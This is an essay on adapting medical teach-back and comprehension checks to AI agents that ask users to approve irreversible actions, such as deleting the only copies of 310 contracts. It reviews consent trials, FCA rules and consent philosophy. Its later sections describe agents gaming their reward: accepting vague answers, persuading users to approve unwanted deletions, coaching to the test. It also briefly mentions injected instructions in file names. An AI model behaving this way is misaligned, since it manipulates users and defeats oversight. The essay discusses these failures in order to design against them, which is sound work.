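Clinicians developed teach-back for talking to patients. Seely, Higgs and colleagues (2022), in *The “teach-back” method improves surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, wrote out a full script for a surgeon seeking consent to remove a gallbladder. After explaining the operation's risks and benefits, the surgeon:

1. says "I want to make sure I explained this to you well" and asks the patient to describe, in their own words, the risks, benefits and alternatives;
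2. listens to the answer and thanks the patient;
3. goes over the key points and corrects specific mistakes;
4. asks the patient to explain it all again, repeating that the aim is to check the explanation;
5. listens, clears up anything still wrong, and only then asks for consent.

The first sentence puts the burden on the surgeon. Without it, teach-back can sound like "Tell me what I just told you", which a clinician interviewed for *Expert recommendations on sharing medical information with patients* called condescending. Shersher, Haines and colleagues (2021), in *Definitions and use of the teach-back method in healthcare consultations with patients*, think any definition of teach-back should include such a statement. Patients seem to like the method when clinicians do it this way. The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) describes a study in which 100 patients watched videos of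 a physician using teach-back and a physician asking "Do you understand?", and strongly preferred teach-back, though watching someone else answer is easier than answering.

Step 3 depends on knowing what a good answer contains. The surgeon has a list of key points in mind. An agent needs the material facts written down before it asks, or it may accept a confident answer that leaves one out.

### Repeating and understanding

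The *Guide to Improving Patient Safety in Primary Care Settings*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes teach-back as "more than repeating what they heard". In a case from the expert interviews, a doctor asked a patient who was taking glipizide for diabetes to add a second drug, metformin, twice a day. Three months later the patient's blood sugar was still high because he had thought the new drug replaced the old one. He could probably have repeated "metformin, twice a day" correctly. If the doctor had asked which pills he would take the next morning, his answer would have revealed the misunderstanding.

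In some settings, repeating the instruction back is enough. When an air traffic controller clears a pilot to descend to 6,000 feet, the pilot reads the altitude back and the controller listens for errors. *Effect of blindfolding the lead resuscitator on frequency of closed-loop communication*, a study of veterinary training, traces this kind of exchange to military and aeronautical use. The receiver repeats the request, and the sender confirms it.

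When a pilot reads an instruction back, the controller can tell if the pilot misheard the altitude as "5,000". Readback doesn't reveal that the controller chose the wrong altitude or that the pilot didn't know what the instruction meant. It works because pilots and controllers learn the same vocabulary, so a pilot who hears an instruction correctly nearly always understands it.

By contrast, the owner reads the request on her screen, so she is unlikely to get its wording wrong, but she may not know what deletion does on this drive. Repeating "310 contracts" would only show that she had read the number.

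### What the trials found

Seely and colleagues tested their script on 34 volunteers who played patients, with student doctors as the surgeons. Half the volunteers went through teach-back, and the others were only asked what questions they had. On a ten-item true-or-false quiz, the teach-back group averaged 8.35 and the control group 7.38. Teach-back added about two and a half minutes to the visit.

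This is weak evidence for the method. The teach-back group also heard the key points a second time, which could account for a difference of one question. The researchers had told all the volunteers to consent, so the study can't show whether better understanding would have changed anyone's decision.

In the largest trial of teach-back for consent, *Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back* (2010), Fink and colleagues randomized 575 patients awaiting elective surgery at seven US veterans' hospitals. All the patients used the hospitals' computer-based consent program, which also required one group to recount what they had been told. That group scored 71.4% on a comprehension test, compared with 68.2% for the others, and their consent took 2.6 minutes longer. The gain was largest among patients having surgery on the carotid artery in the neck (73.4% compared with 67.7%),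 but this was one of several subgroups, so the larger gain could be due to chance.

*Patient perceptions of surgical informed consent* (Prochazka, Fink and colleagues, 2014) reports that patients in the same trial's repeat-back group could not sign until they had satisfactorily expressed the key elements of the consent. So everyone in that group passed a teach-back, yet they still got more than a quarter of the test wrong on average. The test may have covered more than the key elements, or the clinicians may have accepted thin explanations, but in either case a pass doesn't show that a person has understood everything.

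Patients in both groups found the consent about equally easy to understand, with 69% of the repeat-back group and 67% of the others strongly agreeing that it was easy. The repeat-back group more often felt that they had received the right amount of information about alternatives to surgery (80% compared with 69%).

Reviews of teach-back are often much more favorable. In *Teach-back*, Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues (2020) judged it effective in 19 of 20 studies. However, only nine of the 20 were randomized trials, and the reviewers rated seven as weak. Several measured something other than understanding. In one, women with breast cancer scored higher on a happiness questionnaire after eight to eleven education sessions of up to two hours each. That result provides very little evidence about the effect of asking someone to explain a decision back.

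More recent reviews reach different conclusions about whether teach-back improves knowledge. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* (Rosa, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of heart patients and found that knowledge and understanding were among the outcomes that improved most consistently. But according to *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı, 2026), a 2026 meta-analysis of randomized trials by Vick and colleagues found no consistent effect on knowledge. The meta-analysis did find improvements in people's confidence and in how well they followed health advice, though the evidence was of low or very low certainty.

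### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement is probably about what counts as teach-back. Shersher and colleagues found that definitions are inconsistent. Şenol and colleagues included trials that combined teach-back with other help. The clearest benefit in their review was that parents measured children's medicine more accurately, but parents in those trials also received help such as picture-based instructions or a standard dosing syringe. One of the nine trials isolated teach-back by adding it to counseling with a visual aid, for 85 caregivers of young children. Teach-back made no significant difference to how close they came to the recommended amount of toothpaste.

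The toothpaste trial also had a strong comparison group, as did the trial by Fink and colleagues. When everyone has already had a good explanation, teach-back has less to correct. This doesn't fully explain Fink's small gain, because patients who scored 68% still had plenty to learn.

Staff may also not have used teach-back as the researchers intended. An earlier review, *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* (Seely, Higgs and Nigh, 2022), describes medical residents who believed they used teach-back 60% of the time but actually used it 2.5% of the time. Actual use rose to 53% after training. Rosa and colleagues found that a main weakness of the studies of heart patients was incomplete reporting of how staff were trained and how closely they followed the method. An agent has an advantage here because its harness can require every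 step and record the result.

The timing of the test matters too. In a study of 171 people with diabetes, reviewed by Talevski and colleagues, adding teach-back to an education program improved immediate recall, but the advantage had disappeared two weeks later. That would be a serious problem for a patient going home with new medicines, but it hardly matters for an approval request, where the person decides right after explaining the action back.

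A more basic problem with applying these trials to approval requests is that they mostly measured whether average knowledge rose, whereas an agent mainly needs to find out whether this user has a mistaken belief that, if corrected, would change her decision. Correcting a few serious mistakes barely changes an average. Fink would have found the same 3.2-point average gain if teach-back had raised the scores of one patient in ten by 32 percentage points and done nothing for the rest.

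The most relevant figure may come from a small study in Talevski and colleagues' review, in which 42 hospital patients learned to use an inhaler. After one round of teach-back, 86% used it correctly, and after a second round everyone did. The study had no comparison group, but the first round identified about six people who would otherwise have gone home using their inhalers incorrectly.

### Explaining the deletion back

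For the shared drive, the agent could show the owner its consequence statement and then ask:

> This explanation may not have been clear. In your own words, what will change on the drive, and what happens if someone needs one of these files next month?

The question avoids giving away the answer. "Do you see that your colleagues will lose the contracts too?" would supply one of the facts it was supposed to test. Here are three possible answers, marked against the four material facts:

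| The owner's answer | The files are deleted, not archived | 310 are the only copies of contracts | Nobody can restore them | Colleagues lose them too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It clears out old stuff so we have more room." | Unclear | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| "You and your colleagues will permanently lose 310 signed contracts. These are the only copies." | Copied | Copied | Copied | Copied |
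| "The signed contracts are gone for good, for everyone here. If we need the lease, I'll have to beg the landlord for his copy." | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated |

The first answer is vague but not wrong, and the owner may know much more than she wrote. The agent should ask about what is missing, starting with an open question such as "What kinds of files are in this batch?"

The second answer contains every fact, but she copied it from the request, down to "you and your colleagues". A simple comparison of the two texts would detect this. She may still have understood, since a busy person might copy a sentence she understands. The agent could ask what a colleague would do if they needed the office lease. If she replies that they would get it out of the recycle bin, the agent has found the mistake and can tell her that the drive has no recycle bin.

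It should then ask again about a different file, such as the Hartley supply agreement, because she could answer a second question about the lease by just repeating the correction. An answer like "We'd have to ask Hartley for theirs" would be good evidence that she has understood.

The third answer is good because it goes beyond the request, which didn't mention the landlord. The agent also learns from it that another copy of the lease exists, which it couldn't have learned from the drive and wouldn't have learned from a multiple-choice question.

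Sometimes a person's answer contradicts the list of facts because the list is wrong. If the owner writes "Those are just scans, the originals are on the accounts drive", contradicting the second fact, the agent should check the accounts drive before correcting her. As with the consequence statement, the facts should come from the harness's own observations. Otherwise, a person who shares the agent's mistake will pass the check.

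### Can a model mark the answers?

A program can mark a multiple-choice answer by looking it up, but a person or a language model has to read a free-text answer. Language models already do this kind of marking in research. In *DischargeBench*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2026) had eight models explain hospital discharge plans to patients simulated by another model. Each simulated patient then answered six open questions about topics like new medicines and when to return to the hospital. A separate model compared each answer with a reference answer taken from the discharge notes and scored it as correct (1), partly correct (0.5) or incorrect (0).

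The researchers also removed the medical details from the simulated patient's instructions before the questions, so that it could answer only from the conversation. An agent's marker has a similar problem with a real person, because the owner may have known about the contracts all along. That doesn't matter for an approval, as long as she knows about them.

Jang and colleagues checked the marking model against physicians' annotations, but all the answers it marked came from a language model. Real users will make typos, leave sentences unfinished and use vague references such as "the Hartley thing", so the model may mark their answers less accurately than tidy, generated ones.

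Average scores are also a poor basis for allowing an irreversible action, because an owner may score well overall but miss the fact that matters. It would be better for the marker to give a separate result for each fact, as in the table, and quote the words that justify it. The harness could then check that the quoted words appear in the answer, which would catch invented quotes.

### Why the agent shouldn't mark alone

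Having the agent that proposed the deletion also mark the answer would be the simplest design, but it is a bad idea even if the agent is a capable model.

The agent can't finish its task until the owner passes the check. If its training rewarded finishing tasks, it may have learned to accept vague answers or hint at the right ones. Surgeons have a similar conflict of interest, and people tend to overrate their own explanations even without one. Talevski and colleagues cite a survey in which 75% of surgeons believed they communicated well with their patients, while only 21% of the patients reported satisfactory communication.

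The agent also judges the owner's answer by its own understanding, which may be wrong. If it has overlooked that a folder is the only copy, it won't notice when the owner's answer leaves that out.

A separate marker could receive only the harness's list of facts, the question and the owner's answer. It wouldn't be given the agent's reasoning or told how long the task had been waiting. This would also make it harder for malicious instructions in a file name, like those in the Copilot attack, to reach the marker through the agent. If the marker and the agent are the same model, the separation is only partial, because they could misread the same sentence in the same way. Using a model from a different developer would probably help, as would having a person review a sample of the marks.

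The agent can still explain why a file is on the list, if it has that information, and write the corrections. But the marker should decide whether each fact is present, and the harness should decide whether the action can go ahead.

### Conversations about consent

Teach-back is a conversation, so it matters whether a model can be trusted to run one. Trials with real patients are encouraging but few. Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies in *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI*, but only five involved AI taking part in obtaining consent. In one trial, patients understood the risks of a procedure better with AI assistance than when a physician led the discussion. In another, on counseling before a vasectomy, consultations took 7.7 minutes with AI and 10.6 without. Providers in that trial also rated their patients' understanding higher with AI (8.8 compared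 with 6.7), though these ratings didn't test comprehension directly.

The reviewers had some concerns about bias in the randomized trials, partly because patients knew whether they were using AI. One of the five studies dates from 2021, before ChatGPT, so the results aren't all about language models. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, a narrower review from 2026, concludes that direct evidence on language models in surgical consent is still limited to simulations and analyses of documents. None of the studies it discusses found that patients understood more.

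The simulations by Jang and colleagues suggest where such conversations go wrong. The best model covered about 70% of the discharge topics, weighted by importance, and its simulated patients scored 0.72 on the open questions. GPT-5.4-nano had the most natural conversations of the eight models, but its patients scored only 0.59. Every model did worse with patients who were anxious or distrustful.

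These models are older and were explaining long, complicated plans, so a current model would probably do better with four facts about a shared drive. But a model that decides for itself what to discuss can still leave out a fact, and then nobody can check whether the owner understands it. The harness should therefore keep the list of facts and continue the conversation until it has covered all of them.

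Much of the conversation could follow a fixed script. *Digitalizing informed consent in healthcare* describes a rule-based chatbot from before ChatGPT that guided patients through consent and gave more detail on request. Users liked controlling the pace and depth. An agent could similarly use fixed questions and corrections, with a language model only to mark the answers.

### Teach-back or fixed questions

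Teach-back added about two and a half minutes in both consent trials, although AHRQ tells clinicians that it doesn't lengthen a visit once they have practiced it. Explaining one deletion should take less time than explaining a surgical operation, though typing is slower than talking. A multiple-choice question might take half a minute.

The advantage of asking for an explanation is that a correct one is hard to guess. Someone who has misunderstood the request has a one in four chance of picking the right multiple-choice option at random, but almost no chance of inventing the right explanation. How much this helps depends on how strict the marker is. Suppose again that 70% of users understand a request. If a strict marker passes 85% of those who understand and 5% of those who don't, a pass raises the probability of understanding to about 98%, compared with 90% for one multiple-choice question.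 If a lenient marker passes 98% and 40%, a pass raises it to only 85%, which is worse than the multiple-choice question.

We can also apply the earlier decision rule to these invented rates. At $1 a minute, teach-back costs $2.50 of the owner's time, and the strict marker catches 95% of misunderstandings but stops 15% of sound approvals. With $4,000 at stake, the check is worth about $186 after costs, almost exactly the same as two independent multiple-choice questions. With $100 at stake, it is worth less than a dollar, and a single multiple-choice question is worth more. The main reasons to use teach-back are therefore that it can catch mistakes nobody thought to put in the options, and that users may know something the agent doesn't.

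Teach-back also relies more on the user's language skills. Someone working in a second language may understand the deletion perfectly and still write a vague sentence about it. Seely and colleagues acknowledge that everyone in their study spoke English as a first language, so this problem couldn't have shown up. Teach-back may still suit less fluent people. In a randomized trial of 408 emergency patients with low health literacy, which Talevski and colleagues rated as strong, it improved comprehension of medicines and follow-up instructions, though those patients could talk to a nurse. An agent should let people answer in any language, or by voice, and offer multiple-choice questions to anyone who prefers them.

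Finally, people can cheat. They can paste the consequence statement into the answer box, or paste the whole request into a chatbot and ask it for an explanation. Comparing the answer with the statement catches only the first. Blocking paste wouldn't fully prevent either, because people can retype the text, and it would hinder people who write their answers elsewhere or use assistive software. Asking for a spoken answer makes cheating more trouble than it's worth for most people. A chatbot can also answer multiple-choice questions.

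An agent can also combine the two methods and have a model draft the multiple-choice questions. *AI meets informed consent*, a commentary on research into consent forms for clinical trials, reports that multiple-choice questions written by a language model agreed well with human annotators. An agent could use these questions for most actions worth checking, and teach-back for the few where the loss would be very large or the situation is too unusual for anyone to have prepared good options.

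## Acting on the answer: proceed, explain again, wait or decline

Letting users retry until they pass would make a check nearly worthless, even with a new question each time, because someone guessing at four-option questions has a 94% chance of getting at least one right in ten tries. But refusing to act after a single wrong answer would be too strict, since many wrong answers come from users who did understand.

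### The test for buyers of risky investments

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, has already had to choose a policy on retakes. It requires firms to test people before selling them certain high-risk investments, including cryptoassets. The current text is in the FCA's *COBS 4.12A Promotion of restricted mass market investments*. For someone buying cryptoassets from a firm for the first time, the main rules are:

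- **Cooling-off.** After the buyer asks to see an offer, the firm waits at least 24 hours before showing it. The firm then asks whether the buyer wants to leave or continue, and must give both options equal prominence.
- **The test.** The firm assesses whether the buyer knows enough to understand the risks. It can do this during the 24 hours, but it must not help with the answers.
- **Retakes.** A buyer who fails can try again immediately, with different questions. The firm may explain in broad terms what the buyer didn't know, but not which answers led to the failure.
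- **Waiting.** After the second failure, and after every later one, the buyer has to wait at least 24 hours. The firm may mention that a retake is possible but must not encourage one.
- **No pass, no purchase.** The firm can't process the order until the buyer passes.

The last rule is unusually strict. Under the general rules in the FCA's *COBS 10 Appropriateness (for non-advised services)*, a firm only has to warn a client who fails the assessment or declines to answer. If the client still wants to go ahead, the firm decides whether to allow it.

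The FCA's *Assessing firms' compliance with 'back end' cryptoasset financial promotions rules* (2024) describes how a sample of crypto firms ran the process. All of them had the 24-hour cooling-off period and the wait after two failures, but many of their tests were easy to pass without knowing much. Some firms offered "all of the above" as an option only when it was the right answer. In another test, the right answer was always much longer than the wrong ones. Some firms gave points to buyers who claimed to know a lot, and some reused the same questions with the answers in a different order. Others drew questions at random from a bank, so a test could skip an important risk.

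Most firms also let buyers pass with one or more wrong answers. The FCA recommends "key" questions that a buyer has to get right. It also suggests that firms allowing unlimited retakes consider at what point repeated failure means the product isn't appropriate. The review covered compliance, so it doesn't show whether buyers understood the risks any better.

An agent shouldn't copy the FCA's rules exactly. The FCA criticizes firms for using the test to teach, because the test is meant to keep out people who don't already understand the risks. The owner of the shared drive, though, has to decide what happens to her own firm's files, so the agent should correct her mistakes. The FCA restricts feedback to stop buyers from just changing their answers. An agent can get much the same protection by asking about a different file after each correction, as in teach-back.

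### What to do after each answer

The limits in this table roughly follow the FCA's. No experiment has established the best number of rounds, so a developer should treat these limits as a starting point.

| The user's response | What the agent does | Limit | Smaller or reversible version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Shows the choices again and carries out the one the user picks | No more questions | Remains among the choices |
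| Wrong answer | Corrects the mistake and asks new questions | Two rounds, then a day's wait and one last round | Offers it after the first wrong answer |
| No answer | Leaves the action undone | One reminder, then the request expires | Offers it in the reminder |
| Refusal to be tested | States the main loss in a sentence and offers a day's wait instead | One attempt to explain | Offers it immediately |
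| A different request | Cancels the action and proposes a new one | An open question after two proposals that miss | Makes it the new proposal, if it fits |

The agent still needs the owner's approval after she answers correctly, because the question about the office lease may make her realize that she wants to keep it. The agent should show her the buttons again, with "Delete only the other 930 files" as prominent as "Delete all 1,240 files". If she still chooses to delete everything, the harness confirms that the list hasn't changed and goes ahead.

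The agent doesn't need to ask her again next week whether the drive has a recycle bin. The FCA similarly requires only one assessment for each type of investment, though it tells firms to consider another if a lot of time has passed. But the next batch may contain other files that exist nowhere else, and the agent learns nothing about those from her answers about the contracts.

If she answers that a colleague could get the lease from the recycle bin, the agent corrects her and asks two new questions. With two independent four-option questions in each round, a check that allows a second round stops 88% of guessers instead of 94%, assuming the explanation teaches them nothing. But people who understood, and who get each question right 95% of the time, fail about 1% of the time instead of 10%. The explanation will probably teach some people something, so a second round seems worthwhile.

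If she fails again, the agent keeps the contracts and offers to delete the other 930 files now. A day's delay hardly affects her, because the contracts probably take up little of the space she wants to free. If she also fails the next day, the agent should decline to delete the contracts and explain why. She can still delete them herself or go through the list with a colleague. If many users fail the same question, the question may be flawed. One firm in the FCA's review used its records to find and fix misleading wording.

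The owner might also close her laptop without answering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses some philosophers who accept silence as consent only where a convention gives it that meaning, such as when a patient doesn't protest while a nurse approaches with a syringe. There is no such convention for deleting files, and a harness shouldn't try to create one with a countdown that ends in deletion. The request should eventually expire, because the list may be out of date when she returns.

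If the owner clicks "Cancel", the agent doesn't need to test her understanding, even if she has misunderstood. *Understanding, interests and informed consent* (Bromwich, 2014) explains why consent and refusal differ in this way. Someone who refuses out of ignorance may miss a benefit, but nobody has wronged her by acting on her body or property without valid permission. The owner can also change her mind after cancelling, whereas she can't reverse a deletion.

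Sometimes the answer is a new instruction, such as "Hang on, I only wanted to get rid of the old installers." The agent should then drop the original request and propose deleting just those, rather than steer the user back to the original plan. The FCA found firms making a similar mistake. When buyers entered a figure about their finances that was outside the permitted range, a message encouraged them to change it to one that fitted.

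### When the user replies "just do it"

Suppose the owner sees the consequence statement and the first question, and types "just do it". She is a competent adult, and nobody is pressuring her. Philosophers disagree about how much she has to understand for her consent to be valid.

Faden and Beauchamp hold the traditional view that informed consent, in their sense of autonomous authorization, requires a person to authorize something intentionally, with substantial understanding and without substantial control by others. She must also understand that she is taking on responsibility and giving someone else the authority to act. If the owner doesn't know that 310 of the files are the only copies, she hasn't given informed consent to deleting them.

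But people can also authorize broadly, letting someone else act within general guidelines. Faden and Beauchamp accept that a patient could autonomously authorize a doctor to make all her treatment decisions. So if the owner means "You may delete things I'd miss, and I'm leaving that to you", that could count as autonomous authorization on their view. The agent can't tell from three words whether she means this or just hasn't read the request.

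Gopal Sreenivasan argued in 2003 that valid consent to research need not require full comprehension. Many patients in clinical trials wrongly believe that everything in the trial is for their own medical benefit, so enforcing the traditional requirement would stop much valuable research. He argued that their consent can still be valid if the trial has passed independent review and its direct benefits to them outweigh its risks, because their interests are then safe despite the mistake. Sreenivasan (2007) adds in *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?* that the traditional view treats an ethical aspiration as a minimum standard and makes investigators entirely responsible for comprehension.

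Bromwich replies that very few trials meet this condition, because most involve extra blood draws, scans or biopsies that add risk without helping the patient. Permanently deleting the only copies of contracts doesn't seem to meet it either. If a reliable reviewer could establish that a deletion would benefit the owner whatever she believed about it, there would be little reason to test her understanding.

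Sreenivasan's later argument, in the recorded University of Oxford talk *Waiver or Understanding*, is closer to the owner's case. In many jurisdictions, patients can waive some of the information doctors would normally give them. For example, a dying patient who has decided to join the only promising trial may not want to hear details that could scare her off. If she can waive the information and still join, then understanding it can't be necessary for valid consent.

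Sreenivasan argues that respect for autonomy supports the waiver, because forcing information on people makes them decide under conditions they reject. He is willing to accept that the patient must know what kind of information she is giving up. For example, she may need to know that the trial has a particular balance of risks and benefits, but not what that balance is.

A defender of the traditional view could reply that a waiver is a broad authorization, so the patient must understand the arrangement but not every detail. This would remove much of the conflict. The owner has also waived less than the patient, because she refused only the test and the consequence statement is still on her screen.

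Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?*, argue that disclosure and understanding serve different purposes. They imagine a researcher who tells a participant that a drug has risks A and B, and possibly others. If the researcher knows of no others, the participant's consent seems valid. If she knows about risk C and hides it, his consent seems invalid, even though he understands the same facts. Millum and Bromwich conclude from this that disclosure mainly prevents the person asking for consent from controlling the decision by withholding information.

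They think a person has to understand only three things: that someone is asking for consent, how to give or refuse it, and what act it would permit. What counts as the act depends on the context. A patient who agrees to a blood draw hasn't agreed to lose two pints, and an owner who takes "delete" to mean "move to the recycle bin" has arguably agreed to a different act. The lack of other copies of the contracts is more like a risk. On this view, the agent has to disclose it, but her consent could be valid even if she doesn't take it in.

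Even valid consent may not be enough. In another of Millum and Bromwich's examples, Billy stares out of the window while a doctor explains a trial that would implant a device in his brain. They accept that he may understand enough for valid consent, but they still think it would be wrong to enroll him. Researchers also have some duty to help people make good decisions, and that duty is stronger when people have more at stake. Millum and Bromwich conclude that researchers should sometimes test understanding. This duty seems to be the best justification for a comprehension check, since it also explains why an agent should skip the check when little is at stake.

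Experts' reactions to a low-risk case fit this view. In *Exploring Understanding of "Understanding"*, Beskow and Weinfurt (2019) asked a panel of experts about consent to donating samples to a biobank for research. The panel had agreed on which facts donors must understand, then saw data showing that a third of potential donors hadn't understood them all, even after a review and a retest. For several of these facts, more than 30% of the panel were unwilling to exclude people who had missed them.

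Other philosophers cited in the Stanford entry think consent can be valid if people know they understand poorly and choose to go ahead anyway. This suggests that an agent told to "just do it" could reply, "This permanently deletes the only copies of 310 contracts. You can answer two questions now, or decide about the contracts tomorrow." The agent could also offer to delete the other 930 files immediately.

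The next day, the agent would ask whether to keep or delete the contracts, and do what she chose without testing her understanding. A wait won't correct a mistaken belief about the recycle bin, so it is a weaker safeguard than the questions. But it gives her time to reconsider, and gives her colleagues time to object if the agent tells them about the plan. If the loss would be small and entirely hers, the agent should usually accept "just do it" without a wait.

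### Objections

Even a day's wait may seem paternalistic. In a passage quoted in PRIMR's *Informed Consent, Fair Transaction, and Fond Remembrance*, Miller and Wertheimer write that it "seems disrespectful not to recognize the validity" of consent from people who received adequate information but misunderstood it. They are discussing a trial that is favorable to participants, which limits how far their point applies to lost contracts. The agent is also withholding only its own help, since the owner can still delete the files herself. And the wait protects her colleagues, who need the contracts too.

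This reply is much weaker for someone who can't easily use the drive without the agent, perhaps because of a disability. Tests can also be harder for people with low literacy or some disabilities. Someone who understands a request perfectly but misreads one question in five would fail a two-question check 36% of the time.

Dropping the check would leave these users with an explanation they may not have understood. Gutmann Koch (2024) argues that, to reduce inequalities in medical consent, the law should emphasize technical disclosure less and require doctors to make sure patients understand. It would be better to change the format. The FCA expects firms to take account of web accessibility standards and to provide warnings in another language when their audience is unlikely to understand English well. Besides accepting spoken answers, an agent could read the question aloud or let the user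 bring in someone they trust. A user who still can't pass should be able to choose the day's wait, so that a reading difficulty doesn't stop them from managing their own files.

Experts may find the questions insulting. Faden and Beauchamp point out that a physician who knows a procedure well can give informed consent to it without any disclosure, and the FCA's general rules let firms infer knowledge from experience where that is reasonable. An agent could likewise skip questions about how the system works, such as the recycle bin question for the administrator who set up the drive. It should still ask about what is in the batch, because the administrator may not know that it contains the only copies of 310 contracts.

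In an **emergency**, the delay could do damage. Suppose the drive will be full in ten minutes and the firm will then start losing incoming orders. If the owner is there, the agent should show her the consequence statement and act on her choice without testing her understanding first. Deleting the 930 files might solve the problem anyway.

If the owner is away, the agent has no approval to rely on. Doctors who treat an unconscious patient often appeal to presumed consent, which on one interpretation means the patient would have agreed if able to decide. An agent has much less basis for guessing what the owner would want done with her contracts. It should take only reversible steps that she has authorized in advance, such as moving files to another disk. The harness should also measure the free space itself, since an attacker could invent an emergency to get around the check.

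Finally, a company could use a passed test to **shift blame onto the user**. Tests like this already come up in court. Walker Morris' *Day v Forex Capital Markets* describes a client who lost money betting on oil prices early in the pandemic. He argued that the firm had not properly assessed whether its service was appropriate for him, and the court dismissed his entire claim.

Some transfer of responsibility is reasonable. On Faden and Beauchamp's account, a person who authorizes an action takes on some or all of the responsibility for its consequences, but only if the other party carries it out responsibly and without negligence. If the owner correctly answers every question about losing the contracts and chooses to delete them, she is at least partly responsible for the loss. If the agent wrongly told her the files were duplicates, her correct answers don't excuse its mistake.

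The harness should keep the consequence statement, the evidence behind it, the questions, and every answer, including the wrong ones. The FCA requires firms to keep their assessment records for at least five years. The owner should also have access to the record, because if the company records only that she passed, it can use the test to defend itself and she cannot show that the question was misleading.

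## Training an agent to check understanding

A harness can show fixed questions and enforce retake limits, but the agent still has to explain the action and correct the user's mistakes. A developer could train the agent to explain better through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses, a program gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely.

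The basic design has four steps:

1. The agent receives a proposed action and the facts about it.
2. It explains the action to a simulated user, a language model playing a person who hasn't seen those facts.
3. The simulated user answers questions that the agent hasn't seen either.
4. The share of right answers becomes the agent's reward.

The agent doesn't know which facts the test will cover, so its best strategy should be to explain all the important ones. A developer can run thousands of these conversations, which would be slow and expensive with real people.

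### A chatbot trained on its patients' test scores

*Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health* (Jang, Tran and colleagues, 2025) used this design to train NoteAid-Chatbot, which explains hospital discharge notes. The chatbot started as a small version of Meta's Llama model, with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Another model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote 10,000 notes about imaginary patients, with test questions for each.

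The chatbot first learned by imitating example conversations about 8,000 of the notes. The other 2,000 were reserved for reinforcement learning and testing. During reinforcement learning, the chatbot explained a note to GPT-4o-mini, which played the patient and then took a multiple-choice test of five to ten questions. The chatbot's reward was the share of questions GPT-4o-mini answered correctly.

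The reading level of the chatbot's language fell from about US grade 10.8 to 7.2, which is within the range recommended for patient materials. Most of the drop came from imitation, since the level had already reached 7.6 before reinforcement learning began.

The researchers also tested the chatbot on 13 students playing patients. Each student spent 15 minutes in a text chat with an educator who could see a real discharge note, and then took a test on the note.

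| Educator | Students | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Non-expert | 5 | 65.0% |
| NoteAid-Chatbot | 4 | 71.9% |
| Expert | 4 | 75.0% |

This is very weak evidence that the chatbot teaches better than a non-expert. The gap between them is less than one question per student, and the groups were too small for a significance test. The scores are also hard to interpret. Each question was supposed to have one right answer, one plausible wrong answer and one "bizarre" one, so a student who had learned nothing could rule out the bizarre answer and get about half the questions right by guessing. No students talked to a version of the chatbot without reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show whether rewarding comprehension helped people.

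Some of the trained chatbot's messages were barely intelligible. In one, it told the simulated patient that a thing worth tracking "isn't feeling fatigued anymore quickly enough within those first few weeks". The reading-level formula measures word and sentence length, so it can't detect nonsense. The reward wouldn't penalize nonsense either, as long as GPT-4o-mini could still answer the questions. Jang, Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether the chatbot made false statements.

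NoteAid-Chatbot helps patients understand, but no action depends on whether the patient passes the test, and the simulated patient has no decision to make. Training an agent to check understanding before a user approves an action needs a reward that covers the user's decision as well as their understanding.

### A reward for approval checks

One possible reward is:

R = Q − s · W − b · B − t · n

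- Q is the share of withheld questions about the material facts that the simulated user answers correctly.
- W is 1 if an action goes ahead that the user would have refused knowing all the material facts, and 0 otherwise.
- B is 1 if the check or the user blocks an action that the user would have wanted, and 0 otherwise.
- n is the number of messages the user has to answer.
- s, b and t set how much each of these costs.

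The final decision is correct when W and B are both 0. In a simulation, the developer can tell which decision is correct because they write the user's needs. For example, they can specify that the owner of the shared drive still rents the office and will need the lease.

Suppose a developer leaves out W, reasoning that a user who scores well on the questions will make good decisions anyway. Consider two agents that explain the facts equally well. One then leaves the decision to the user. The other adds "Most firms never look at files like these again." Half of the training cases are actions the user would want. With the neutral agent, users approve 90% of those and 20% of the unwanted ones. With the reassuring agent, they approve 98% and 60%. If s is 2, b is 1, t is 0.05 and each conversation takes two messages, the average rewards are:

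| Agent | Q | W | B | Full reward | Reward without W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Reassuring | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.79 |

Without W, a refusal sometimes lowers the agent's reward, but an approval never does. Training would therefore favor the reassuring agent, even though its users approve three times as many unwanted actions. The users' test scores would not reveal this problem, because they know the facts but the agent has persuaded them not to care.

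The full reward can fail in the same way if unwanted actions are as rare in training as they probably are in real use. If only 1% of the cases are unwanted, the reassuring agent earns 0.77 and the neutral one 0.70. The neutral agent earns more only if an unwanted action is at least 20 times as bad as blocking a wanted one. For the contracts, that ratio is 400 to 1, so s should depend on how much the user could lose.

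The other terms matter too. Without B, an agent could do well by frightening everyone into refusing, and without Q, it could steer users to the right button without teaching them anything. Steering might work in a simulation, where the developer has written down what the user needs, but a real agent often doesn't know what its user would want to keep.

### Easy questions and coaching

An agent may have to write some questions itself, such as a follow-up to a wrong answer. If its reward depended on the user answering those correctly, it would learn to ask easy questions like "Will this delete files?" The reward should therefore depend only on the user's answers to the withheld questions.

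Withheld questions can also be too easy. A simulated user might guess the answer from general knowledge or from the wording of the options. The developer can catch this by asking the questions before the agent has explained anything and replacing any that the simulated user already gets right.

Coaching is harder to prevent. After thousands of conversations, an agent can learn what the tests usually cover without seeing one in advance. If the right answer is nearly always that nobody can restore the files, the agent may learn to say so every time, even when the files can be restored from a trash folder. The training cases therefore need to include actions that are less serious than they look.

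NoteAid-Chatbot's training came close to coaching for the test. GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the example conversations, was given the test questions and told to make sure the educator asked and answered them. The chatbot then learned by imitating these conversations.

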